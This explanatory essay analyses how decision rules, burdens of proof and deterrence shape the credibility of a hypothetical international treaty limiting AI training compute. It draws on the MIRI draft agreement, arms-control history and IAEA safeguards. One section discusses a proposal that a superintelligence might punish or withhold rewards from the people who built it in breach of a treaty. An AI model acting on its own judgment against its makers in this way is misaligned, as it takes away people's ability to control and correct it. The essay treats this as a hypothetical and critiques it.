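# Enforcing international agreements on AI development: how decision rules affect credibility

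## What would an agreement on AI development limit, and how would compliance be checked?

An international agreement on AI development would be a treaty limiting the kinds of advanced AI system that states, and companies on their territory, may build. No such treaty is in force, but researchers who fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control have written drafts. The drafts base their structure on nuclear and chemical arms control. The parties accept a limit, someone collects evidence on whether they are keeping to it, and someone acts if a party breaks it.

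Monitoring means collecting that evidence. Verification means judging from the evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement, and enforcement means the measures taken against a party that has broken it. A decision rule specifies who decides whether to act on a verification result, on what evidence, by what vote, by when and with what consequence. A government tempted to cheat will study this rule as closely as it studies the inspectors, to judge how likely the threatened response is. The credibility of enforcement is that likelihood as the government perceives it.

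### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly making small changes to the weights so that the output improves. One such process, from start to finish, is a training run. Its size is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP, and the larger runs take well over 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).

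A treaty could limit the total computation, measured in FLOP, used in a training run. This total is a rough measure of danger, because models have become more capable partly through larger runs and partly through better algorithms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the size of a run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk".

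Large training runs need AI chips, specialised processors that carry out great numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 a second at the numerical precision usual in training. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast cabling the chips need to work as one machine. The same chips are also used for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are doing training or inference.

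Verification proposals start with chips mainly because chips, unlike algorithms, can't leave a country on a memory stick or in somebody's head. Chips are also expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and they come from a narrow supply chain with few points to watch. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because a hidden data centre may be difficult to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

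A chip's location does not show who is using it. Before new American restrictions in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A register of chips would have to deal with both foreign rentals and smuggling.

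### What one draft would forbid

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a full draft agreement with treaty articles and commentary. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is meant to postpone systems that far outdo humans at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join.

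The limits are these:

| What a developer or owner has | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|
| A new training run above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Prohibited |
| A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| A run below 10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") | Nothing |
| Chips with the combined power of more than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility, so the owner has to declare them |

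The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of that size. The draft sets the threshold this low because, as it acknowledges, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a threshold set too high could lead to harm that a later amendment could not undo.

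Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each reaches half its rated speed in practice, or 5×10^14 FLOP a second, together they would need two weeks to reach the Monitored Threshold and about four years to reach the Strict Threshold. Somebody who keeps a cluster just under the 16-chip limit could therefore pass the lower threshold undetected, but would need years to pass the upper one. Finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP within a month would take nearly 800 chips, which are much harder to hide.

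These numbers remain valid only as long as algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 1/81 as much in four years, which is almost down to the Monitored Threshold. In response, the draft allows the parties to change the thresholds later, and it bans research that makes training more efficient or undermines verification. The research ban is the more controversial half of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. It is also much harder to check by counting hardware.

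### Ways of checking

Both MIRI documents describe a mixture of old-fashioned and speculative methods, and none of them suffices alone.

| Method | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | That a site has the power supply and cooling of a large data centre, or that someone has bought chips without reporting them |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a declared facility holds and, if the inspectors leave cameras behind, whether any of them go elsewhere |
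| Chip registers | Where every chip ought to be, from the factory onwards, so that a missing one leaves a gap in the books |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Roughly where a chip is and, in more ambitious designs, whether the contents of its memory match the work that its owner declared |
| Rerunning declared workloads | Whether the computation that an operator reported is the one that the chips carried out |
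| Whistleblowers and interviews | Concealment, intent and forbidden research, which may leave no trace in the hardware |

A chip can prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time gives a maximum distance between the chip and each server. This method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another device. A verifier can also check compliance by rerunning an operator's workloads, but this requires the operator's code and data. Because these are valuable secrets, the check has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, and none exists yet.

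Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. One exception may be a tamper-proof processor that sits beside the AI chip and supervises it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also argue that inspectors need less technology if they can enter a data centre, count the chips and stay there. Whether the United States or China would allow the other's inspectors to do this is a political question, though the MIRI draft assumes continuous physical access at the start.

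Scher and Thiergart call the combination of these methods compute accounting. An operator keeps a log of what its chips did, verifiers test parts of the log, and the operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a forbidden run. A hypothetical data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for about 1.3×10^24 FLOP at half speed. If verifiers can confirm 600,000 of those hours, the remaining 120,000 are enough for about 2×10^23 FLOP. That is too little for a banned run at this site alone, but it is some twenty times the Monitored Threshold, so the operator could have carried out an unapproved run. Five data centres with the same number of unverified hours, working together, could just about have carried out a banned run.

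### From signal to finding to response

The 120,000 missing chip-hours may point to a secret training run, but they may equally come from broken chips, a careless log or a confidential but permitted job. Several decisions therefore lie between finding the gap and imposing a sanction.

First, someone has to decide whether the gap warrants a question to the government concerned, and how long that government has to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, another state or the treaty's own staff may want a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The treaty must specify who can demand one and whether anyone can stop it. Technical experts then assess the inspectors' evidence and write a report, but only an authorised body can make a finding of non-compliance, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. The treaty needs a standard of proof and a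 voting rule for that decision. The response to a finding may be automatic, or it may need a second vote, in which the members have to agree on a penalty that will also harm their own interests.

A member that wants to violate the agreement can exploit a weak decision rule by disputing the signal of a violation, delaying the inspectors, questioning the experts or collecting votes. Better sensors make the signal harder to dispute, but they do little against a member that can block the vote.

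The main text of the MIRI draft covers the monitoring of chips in much more detail than enforcement. Countries would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then turn to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If the council also rules on violations, one of its two members may be the accused, so its voting rules, which are in the draft's articles, would matter in practice.

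The draft leaves the world's chips in existence, and Scher and colleagues admit that this may shorten breakout time, which is how long a party needs to obtain what the agreement forbids once it starts violating. On the same assumptions as before, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^26 in a little over three weeks. Superintelligence might take far more than that, or might not be reachable this way at all. Still, a procedure that gives each side 60 days to comment would be too slow for such machines. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, and slow procedures would do less damage.

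The verification research that circulated in 2025 mostly leaves enforcement to others. Scher and Thiergart state that they do not deal with it, and they assume strong political will for cooperation. This is a reasonable division of work, since a treaty that nobody can verify has little need for a voting rule. But estimates of what inspectors could detect are therefore little help in predicting whether anyone would act on their findings.

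### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from a treaty limiting AI development. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic consultations in September 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They described the dialogue's subject differently, however. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue".

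The US-China AI incident channel is far more modest than a treaty body, but it already raises the questions that a decision rule has to settle. As of September, the two governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. In mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The next round of talks was scheduled for 27 November,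 according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to VOA, Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

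Chinese advisers also seem to have little appetite for limits. At a forum in Hong Kong, several of them rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, did favour safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation. For now, the two sides seem to agree on little more than reporting accidents.

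The White House accord of 29 September 2026 puts no obligation on any state. It is a voluntary text that Trump signed with six technology companies, and it covers internal controls and outside auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

A dispute between the United States and China shows on a small scale what happens when nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement. In November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of unspecified countermeasures, The Straits Times reported. A few days later the ministry extended China's pause on curbs on mineral exports to the United States, and a researcher at the ministry said China still had "many options". China decided for itself that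 the United States had broken its word and did not say how or when it would respond.

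## Why is detecting a violation not enough to deter it?

A government considering breaking an arms agreement has to guess whether the other parties will notice and how they will respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate of his day gave too much weight to detection. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He returned to the point in *After Detection – What?* (1961), published in Foreign Affairs.

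Even a very high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", a phrase from Iklé's 1961 article quoted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001). A violator can discourage a reaction by making other governments unwilling to respond, perhaps through threats or offers of trade. It can circumvent the reaction by letting them act but keeping what it gained, for example by giving up part of a forbidden stock and hiding the rest. It can absorb the reaction by putting up with the penalty, as North Korea did when it ignored a series of UN Security Council resolutions.

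The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is an unusually clear test of Iklé's point. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one some 700 km from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. American officials had thought this violation very unlikely, because such a radar was almost certain to be seen. According to *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a study of four violations (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the likelihood of detection did not stop the Soviets, who expected a response they could tolerate. But the United States insisted for six years that the radar be removed, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. This firmness came too late to deter the violation, because the Soviet Union had decided to build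 the radar before it knew how firm the United States would be.

### Restoring the balance or punishing the violator

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions might impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that they would probably fail without military measures behind them. He divided those measures into restorative and punitive ones.

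Restorative measures bring back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé mostly had in mind a nuclear test ban, under which the injured country would start testing again. The violator risks very little by cheating. If nobody notices, it gets ahead, and if somebody does, both sides are back where they started, except that the violator has the results of its early tests. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Sometimes the injured country doesn't want to restore the balance. Roberts points out that the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to a Russian violation.

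Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé wanted the injured states to treat a violation as a sign of aggressive intentions, abandon negotiated restraint and rearm, so that the violator would face stronger rivals for years. There is some historical support for this. Andrew Blandford, a legal scholar who studied security commitments since the Second World War, found that states that broke them provoked hostile alliances and rearmament by their rivals, and lost informal cooperation. But Iklé said the injured states must themselves be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and a greater risk of an arms race.

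This form of punishment suits an AI agreement poorly. The equivalent of rearming would be an unrestricted race to build more powerful systems, which the parties signed the agreement to avoid. If they believe the race could end with a system nobody controls, they have good reason not to start it, and the violator knows this. Trade sanctions or a cut in the supply of chips would be more credible, though both take time to have an effect.

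### A condition for deterrence

Iklé's argument fits into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the other parties detect a violation in time to act, and *q* the chance that they respond effectively once they have detected it. The chance that a violation ends in punishment is then *p* times *q*. Let *G* be what the violator gains if it gets away with the violation, and *L* what it loses if the others punish it. A state that weighs these outcomes by their probability will comply if

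*pqL* > (1 − *pq*)*G*,

which is the same as saying that *pq* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, punishment has to be more than 25% likely.

| Detection (*p*) | Response (*q*) | Punishment (*pq*) | Average result of cheating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | +0.28 | Cheat |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | Cheat |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.08 | Comply |

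Even perfect detection would not deter this state, because the chance that a violation is detected and draws a response, *pq*, can never exceed *q*, the chance of a response once it is detected. A modest rise in *q* would help. But if the detection rate, *p*, were 0.2, even a certain response would not deter this state, so a treaty needs both reliable detection and a likely response.

The inequality also shows that restoration is a weak deterrent. If the others only take back the gain, *L* is zero, and cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. In practice, the violator also loses the money it spent on the secret programme, but this is probably small compared with what it stood to gain.

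The condition simplifies by treating the violation as a single gamble and the response as either fully effective or useless. The values of *p* and *q* are whatever the tempted government believes, which may be far from the truth, as the Krasnoyarsk case shows. *G* and *L* are measured from the position of a state that complies and is left in peace, but for some rulers that position is already dreadful. According to Koch and colleagues, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed the survival of their regimes was at stake. Such a ruler has much to gain from cheating and little more to lose.

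Lippitz and Strait (1989), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, give a more general version in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*. They compare the average results of evading and complying, and allow for the possibility that the inspecting side accuses an innocent party. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose that a wrongly punished state also loses 3. With a false alarm rate of 5%, *pq* has to exceed about 0.29 in the example above, so the combination in the third row of the table no longer deters evasion. Any false alarm rate above roughly 2.7% has the same effect. Demanding stronger proof would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more violators escape.

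Lippitz and Strait assume that evidence that leads to no response is "of little concern" to the evader. They also show that an extra inspection can backfire. Suppose the United States would have acted on satellite evidence alone, but now waits for inspectors to confirm it. The other side can refuse them entry, move the weapons or hide them, and when the inspectors find nothing, the case for acting is weaker than before. But inspectors can also turn a vague suspicion into proof, and their visits make concealment harder, which reduces the gain from cheating. Which effect is larger depends partly on the rule that links evidence to action. A commentary on cyberattacks, The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, argues similarly that better technology for identifying an attacker strengthens deterrence only if it makes the defender more willing to retaliate.

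### When the prize is very large

Some governments and researchers expect the gain from winning the AI race to be enormous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work) to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter".

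Whether they are right hardly matters for deterrence, because a government tempted to violate the agreement acts on what it expects. Here is how the condition changes as the expected gain grows.

| Gain (*G*) | Chance of punishment needed if the loss is 3 | Loss needed if punishment is 27% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 77% | 27 |
| 100 | 97% | 270 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 2,700 |

With a prize of 100, a 90% chance of detection no longer deters a violation, even if a response is certain to follow. At that detection rate and a loss of 3, a guaranteed response can deter a gain of at most 27. So inspectors become more important again when the stakes are high, and both they and the governments behind them have to be almost infallible, which has never been true of any treaty. The alternative is a larger penalty, but there is a limit to what one state can do to another, and few people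 would believe a threat to destroy a nuclear power.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theoretic study of two states that could each race, comply or cheat in secret, concludes that a state is partly deterred if it expects to share in the catastrophe that its cheating might cause. Suppose a government values the prize at 100 and a disaster at −300, and believes that a successful project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Its expected gain is then only 20. At 25% the expected gain is zero, and the government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. The column in The New Indian Express describes a related result from a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, a trailing country stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut.

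Whether an agreement holds therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes AI to be. Two governments that both expect a serious risk of disaster could make do with mediocre inspectors. But if one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, it sees only what it could gain by breaking the agreement. According to the same column, Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax".

### Why enforcers hold back

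Governments that catch a violator have often done little, and the most obvious reason is that enforcement is burdensome. In three of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied, the violator usually had much more at stake than the enforcers. Germany in the 1920s wanted to become a great power again, while by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar, the only one of the four disputes that involved just two states. America's allies did not take that violation very seriously, and Koch and colleagues doubt that the allies would have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

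Somebody cheated in all four cases, so they are a poor guide to how often threats work. A government that considers cheating and decides against it leaves few documents behind. Koch and colleagues accept that the sample may look skewed, but reply that arms control agreements nobody ever violated are rare. This only partly answers the objection, since a treaty can be violated once and still have prevented several other violations.

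Enforcers also have other interests in their relations with the violator. Iklé predicted that an injured state would hesitate to pursue a past violation if doing so endangered long-term policies that looked more promising. The Security Council's handling of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War supports his prediction. The Council at first agreed that Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and it backed the inspectors for some years. According to Roberts, some permanent members then became eager for Iraqi oil, and some suspected that the United States would keep the sanctions in place until Saddam fell, whatever the inspectors found. Iraq had to do little more than encourage these divisions to weaken enforcement.

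A government reluctant to punish a violation can also dispute the evidence. In the Yellow Rain affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to convince friendly governments. Many concluded that they could not trust America to handle evidence reliably. Roberts adds that arguing with the United States about the evidence is more convenient than committing to penalties against the violator. Outsiders cannot easily tell sincere doubt from an excuse, and a violator can encourage both. A commentary by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how states that use disinformation and deniable forces create just enough confusion to delay an accusation while they permanently change the situation.

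Finally, a violation may threaten only some of the parties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Roberts observes that its Middle Eastern members showed little interest in North Korea's programme, and that East Asian states cared equally little about Iraq's. An AI agreement might do better, since a system that escaped human control would presumably not stay within one country's borders. But a government has to believe in that danger before it will give up trade to prevent it. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China may well decide that the violation is for others to deal with.

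### What had improved by 2001

By the time Roberts wrote, forty years after Iklé, enforcers were in a much stronger position. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, whereas Iklé had discussed little besides a proposed test ban. Many treaties had bodies to deal with disputes, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can investigate accusations. States had learned to aim sanctions more precisely, for instance at companies that traded in forbidden goods. All five permanent members of the Security Council belonged to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the worst violators were isolated, fairly weak states.

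Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Complaints could also get lost in the new bodies. One US defence secretary called the commission that handled disputes with the Soviet Union "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations disappeared. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed about what to do about Iraq and North Korea, even though nobody could seriously dispute North Korea's violation. Roberts concluded that the problem had changed "hardly at all" since 1961, although the context had changed fundamentally.

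Later events were consistent with his pessimism, when North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that detection was still useful. The inspectors could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty or building weapons, but they exposed its violations and gave other states a legitimate basis for a joint response. This is a fair defence of the inspectors. In the deterrence condition, public proof can raise *q* as well as *p*, though in this case it evidently did not raise *q* enough.

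Roberts had some hope of joint action partly because the violators of his time were weaker than the great powers. Under the MIRI draft, the violator could be one of the two powers in charge, so this reason for hope would be missing.

### Who punishes a winner?

Breaking an agreement on AI could bring a very large gain. To address this problem, Manheim (October 2026) proposes in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks such an agreement deserves to lose more than they gained by it.

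Setting the penalty at a fixed multiple of the gain is appealing partly because the size of the gain then doesn't affect whether the penalty deters. A loss of three times the gain deters whenever punishment is more than 25% likely, whether the gain is 1 or 1,000. But a loss only slightly larger than the gain deters only if the chance of punishment is at least about 50%. If the chance is 18%, as in the first row of the earlier example, the loss has to be more than four and a half times the gain.

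The harder part is finding someone able to punish the violator. Before the forbidden project succeeds, other states can still cut off its chips and money. Afterwards, if the AI gives as decisive an advantage as people fear, the violator may be stronger than all of them together. RAND's study argues that inspections also deter less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish a violator. It therefore advises states to make what each receives after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand, and to set up these arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

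Manheim answers that the superintelligence itself would do the punishing. He argues that a system with broadly human values would understand treachery and would probably learn of the public agreement from its training data. It could then refuse to reward the people who built it in breach of a treaty, or punish them. Refusing the reward would be restoration in Iklé's sense, with the weakness he described, so the idea needs a real chance of punishment. That chance wouldn't have to be large if the gain from cheating were modest. In the example with a gain of 1, a loss of 3 and an 18% chance of punishment by other states, a further 9% chance that the system punishes a successful cheat would be enough to deter cheating.

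The violator builds the system, so a government that secretly breaks a treaty to gain power over its rivals will try to make the system obey it, and will be deterred only if it expects to fail. Manheim concedes that an AI might serve its makers' intentions and disregard earlier commitments, but replies that building such an AI would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. Perhaps, but a government that already trusts its army and secret police to follow orders may not see obedience as a defect. A benevolent superintelligence also might not punish anyone once punishment could no longer prevent the damage.

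Manheim claims only that such a declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right, and making one would require almost nothing. But no government could rely on it as its main protection, so other states would have to detect the violation, agree that it happened and act before the project succeeds.

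## How sure must an international body be before it declares a violation?

Evidence of a treaty violation is seldom conclusive, so a body that demands stronger proof to avoid false alarms will miss more real violations.

How much proof the body should ask for depends on what each mistake costs. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the party has broken the agreement. If the body acts against an innocent party, the cost is C_false. If it holds back and the party is guilty, the cost is C_missed. On average, acting costs (1 − *P*) × C_false and holding back costs *P* × C_missed. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

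*P* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false alarm and a missed violation are equally harmful, the body should declare a violation when it is more than 50% likely. If a missed violation does nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and treaty members will disagree about them because they fall on different countries. A false alarm mostly harms the wrongly accused state, while a missed violation mostly harms its rivals. Two governments can therefore agree, from the same inspectors' report, that a violation is 40% likely and still vote differently.

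### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 data centres under an AI treaty are violating it. Analysts of satellite images flag 90% of the violators and mistakenly flag 5% of the compliant sites. They therefore flag 18 violators and 49 compliant sites, so only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or about 27%, are violators. Although the analysts are seldom wrong about any one site, false alarms outnumber correct ones because so many more sites comply than violate.

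Auditors of the chip register, who have the same error rates as the satellite analysts, now check the 67 flagged sites. If the two groups' mistakes are independent, the auditors will flag about 16 of the 18 violators and two or three of the 49 compliant sites, so a site that both groups flag has about an 87% chance of being in violation.

Whether 27% or 87% is enough depends on what the body wants to do. The costs in this table are invented.

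| Response | C_false | C_missed | Threshold | One alarm (27%) | Two alarms (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspection | 1 | 9 | 10% | Act | Act |
| Trade sanctions | 3 | 2 | 60% | Wait | Act |
| Military force | 19 | 1 | 95% | Wait | Wait |

The responses would stay in the same order under other plausible figures. An unnecessary inspection wastes time and may expose a trade secret, but an unnecessary air strike could start a war. A single threshold for every response would have to be high enough for the most serious one. The body then couldn't send inspectors when the probability of a violation was 27%, even though an inspection is the obvious way to find out more. If inspectors with the same error rates as the auditors visit the site and find nothing, the probability drops from 27% to just under 4%.

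C_missed also depends on how much time the body has to act. While it can still inspect, delaying sanctions for a few weeks does little harm. If the violator could finish its project in those weeks, delay is much more harmful, so the threshold of evidence for sanctions falls and the body will punish more innocent parties.

Someone who thinks a missed violation could lead to human extinction might set C_missed at a thousand times C_false. The threshold is then 0.1%, far below the 2% probability of a violation at a data centre before any alarm, so the formula tells the body to act against every data centre in the world. That is a reasonable argument for constantly inspecting everyone, but not for sanctioning everyone, because the treaty would soon collapse. Very high stakes are a better reason for strict limits and constant monitoring than for making accusations on slight evidence.

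Two alarms are much weaker evidence if both can be wrong for the same reason. For example, the satellite analysts and the auditors might both be relying on one informant's tip about a shell company. If the auditors always repeat the analysts' conclusion, the probability of a violation stays at 27%. If they repeat it half the time and judge independently otherwise, the probability is about 40%, still below the table's threshold for sanctions. A body that assumed the two alarms were independent would wrongly put it at 87%.

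The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 2%. If 10% of data centres were violators, the probability of a violation after a single alarm would be 67%, which is enough for sanctions. A government with a bad record would start from a higher figure, so it could face sanctions on evidence that would only prompt an inspection in another state. This is statistically sound, but states that join a treaty generally expect equal treatment.

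### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that bears the burden of proof loses. In the hypothetical data centre, for example, verifiers could not confirm 120,000 chip-hours in a month, enough for an unapproved run of 2×10^23 FLOP.

If the treaty body has to prove a violation, it needs evidence that the chips carried out a prohibited run. Without a reliable log it will probably fail, and the operator goes unpunished whether it was careless or broke the agreement. This burden of proof protects honest states from the consequences of an accident, but it also favours violators, especially those who destroy their records.

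If the accused state has to prove that it complied, the operator must show what its chips were doing. This rule favours the accuser, but it makes some sense because the operator knows far more about its own chips than any inspector does. An innocent state may still be unable to prove its innocence. In 2002–03, Iraq no longer had its forbidden weapons but could not convince the United States that they were gone.

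A treaty may also let the body report that it cannot verify compliance, so the inspectors don't have to guess what happened during the 120,000 hours. If that report has no consequences, a violator will turn the inspectors away and settle for an "unverified" verdict. If it has the same consequences as a finding of non-compliance, this option favours the enforcers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can report a state without proving a violation. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, known as safeguards, which are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that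 there has been no diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to the negotiators' belief that inspectors could rarely prove diversion because they were unlikely to find an actual bomb. For the same reason, the agreement mentions diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not show what the missing material was for.

The negotiators also wanted to protect states from accusations over minor matters. Before it reports a state, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to explain itself. In Carlson's view, the Board cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion and needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding. By the threshold formula, this standard suits decisions where both mistakes are equally harmful. It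 would be reckless to launch an air strike on that standard, but it may be about right for a referral to the Security Council, whose members then decide for themselves what to do.

"Not able to verify" and "more likely than not" are in some tension, because inspectors who cannot enter a building may have no idea whether diversion is 20% or 80% likely. Carlson argues that a state that refuses to cooperate has already broken the agreement, so the Board needn't decide what it was hiding. He makes an exception for real obstacles, such as a serious safety problem at the site, provided that the state helps the inspectors find another way. This rule would stop states from escaping a finding of violation by blocking inspections, and an AI treaty could adopt it almost unchanged. However, it is one specialist's reading, and Carlson finds it surprising that the IAEA still has no agreed definition of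 either "diversion" or "non-compliance".

The burden of proof can also shift during a case. Carlson presumes that a state that failed to declare nuclear material may have been planning to divert it, and the state must then show otherwise. Under an AI treaty, an unregistered cluster of chips could likewise shift the burden to the state, while a gap in the log of a declared data centre might leave the burden with the inspectors.

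### Which breaches are serious

Governments would soon stop listening to a body that reported every bookkeeping error as a violation. International law has a general test for serious violations. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without a right to do so, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

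In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties can do this if they all agree, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament treaties are the usual example. A secret run far above the limit would probably qualify, so one member's violation could release all the others. The parties can write different rules into the treaty, and they would have good reason to here, since they don't want to restart the race.

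Under Article 60, the importance of the violated provision matters much more than the size of the violation. Under the MIRI draft, someone with slightly more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility would be breaking a central rule but would pose little danger. In practice, the IAEA's Board has also considered size and circumstances. Carlson regards non-compliance as a material breach grave enough for the Security Council, and by 2022 the Board had found six states non-compliant. It made no such finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005–08, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board took this very seriously. Carlson notes that poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings played a part in both cases. He thinks an undeclared enrichment plant could hardly be excused in this way.

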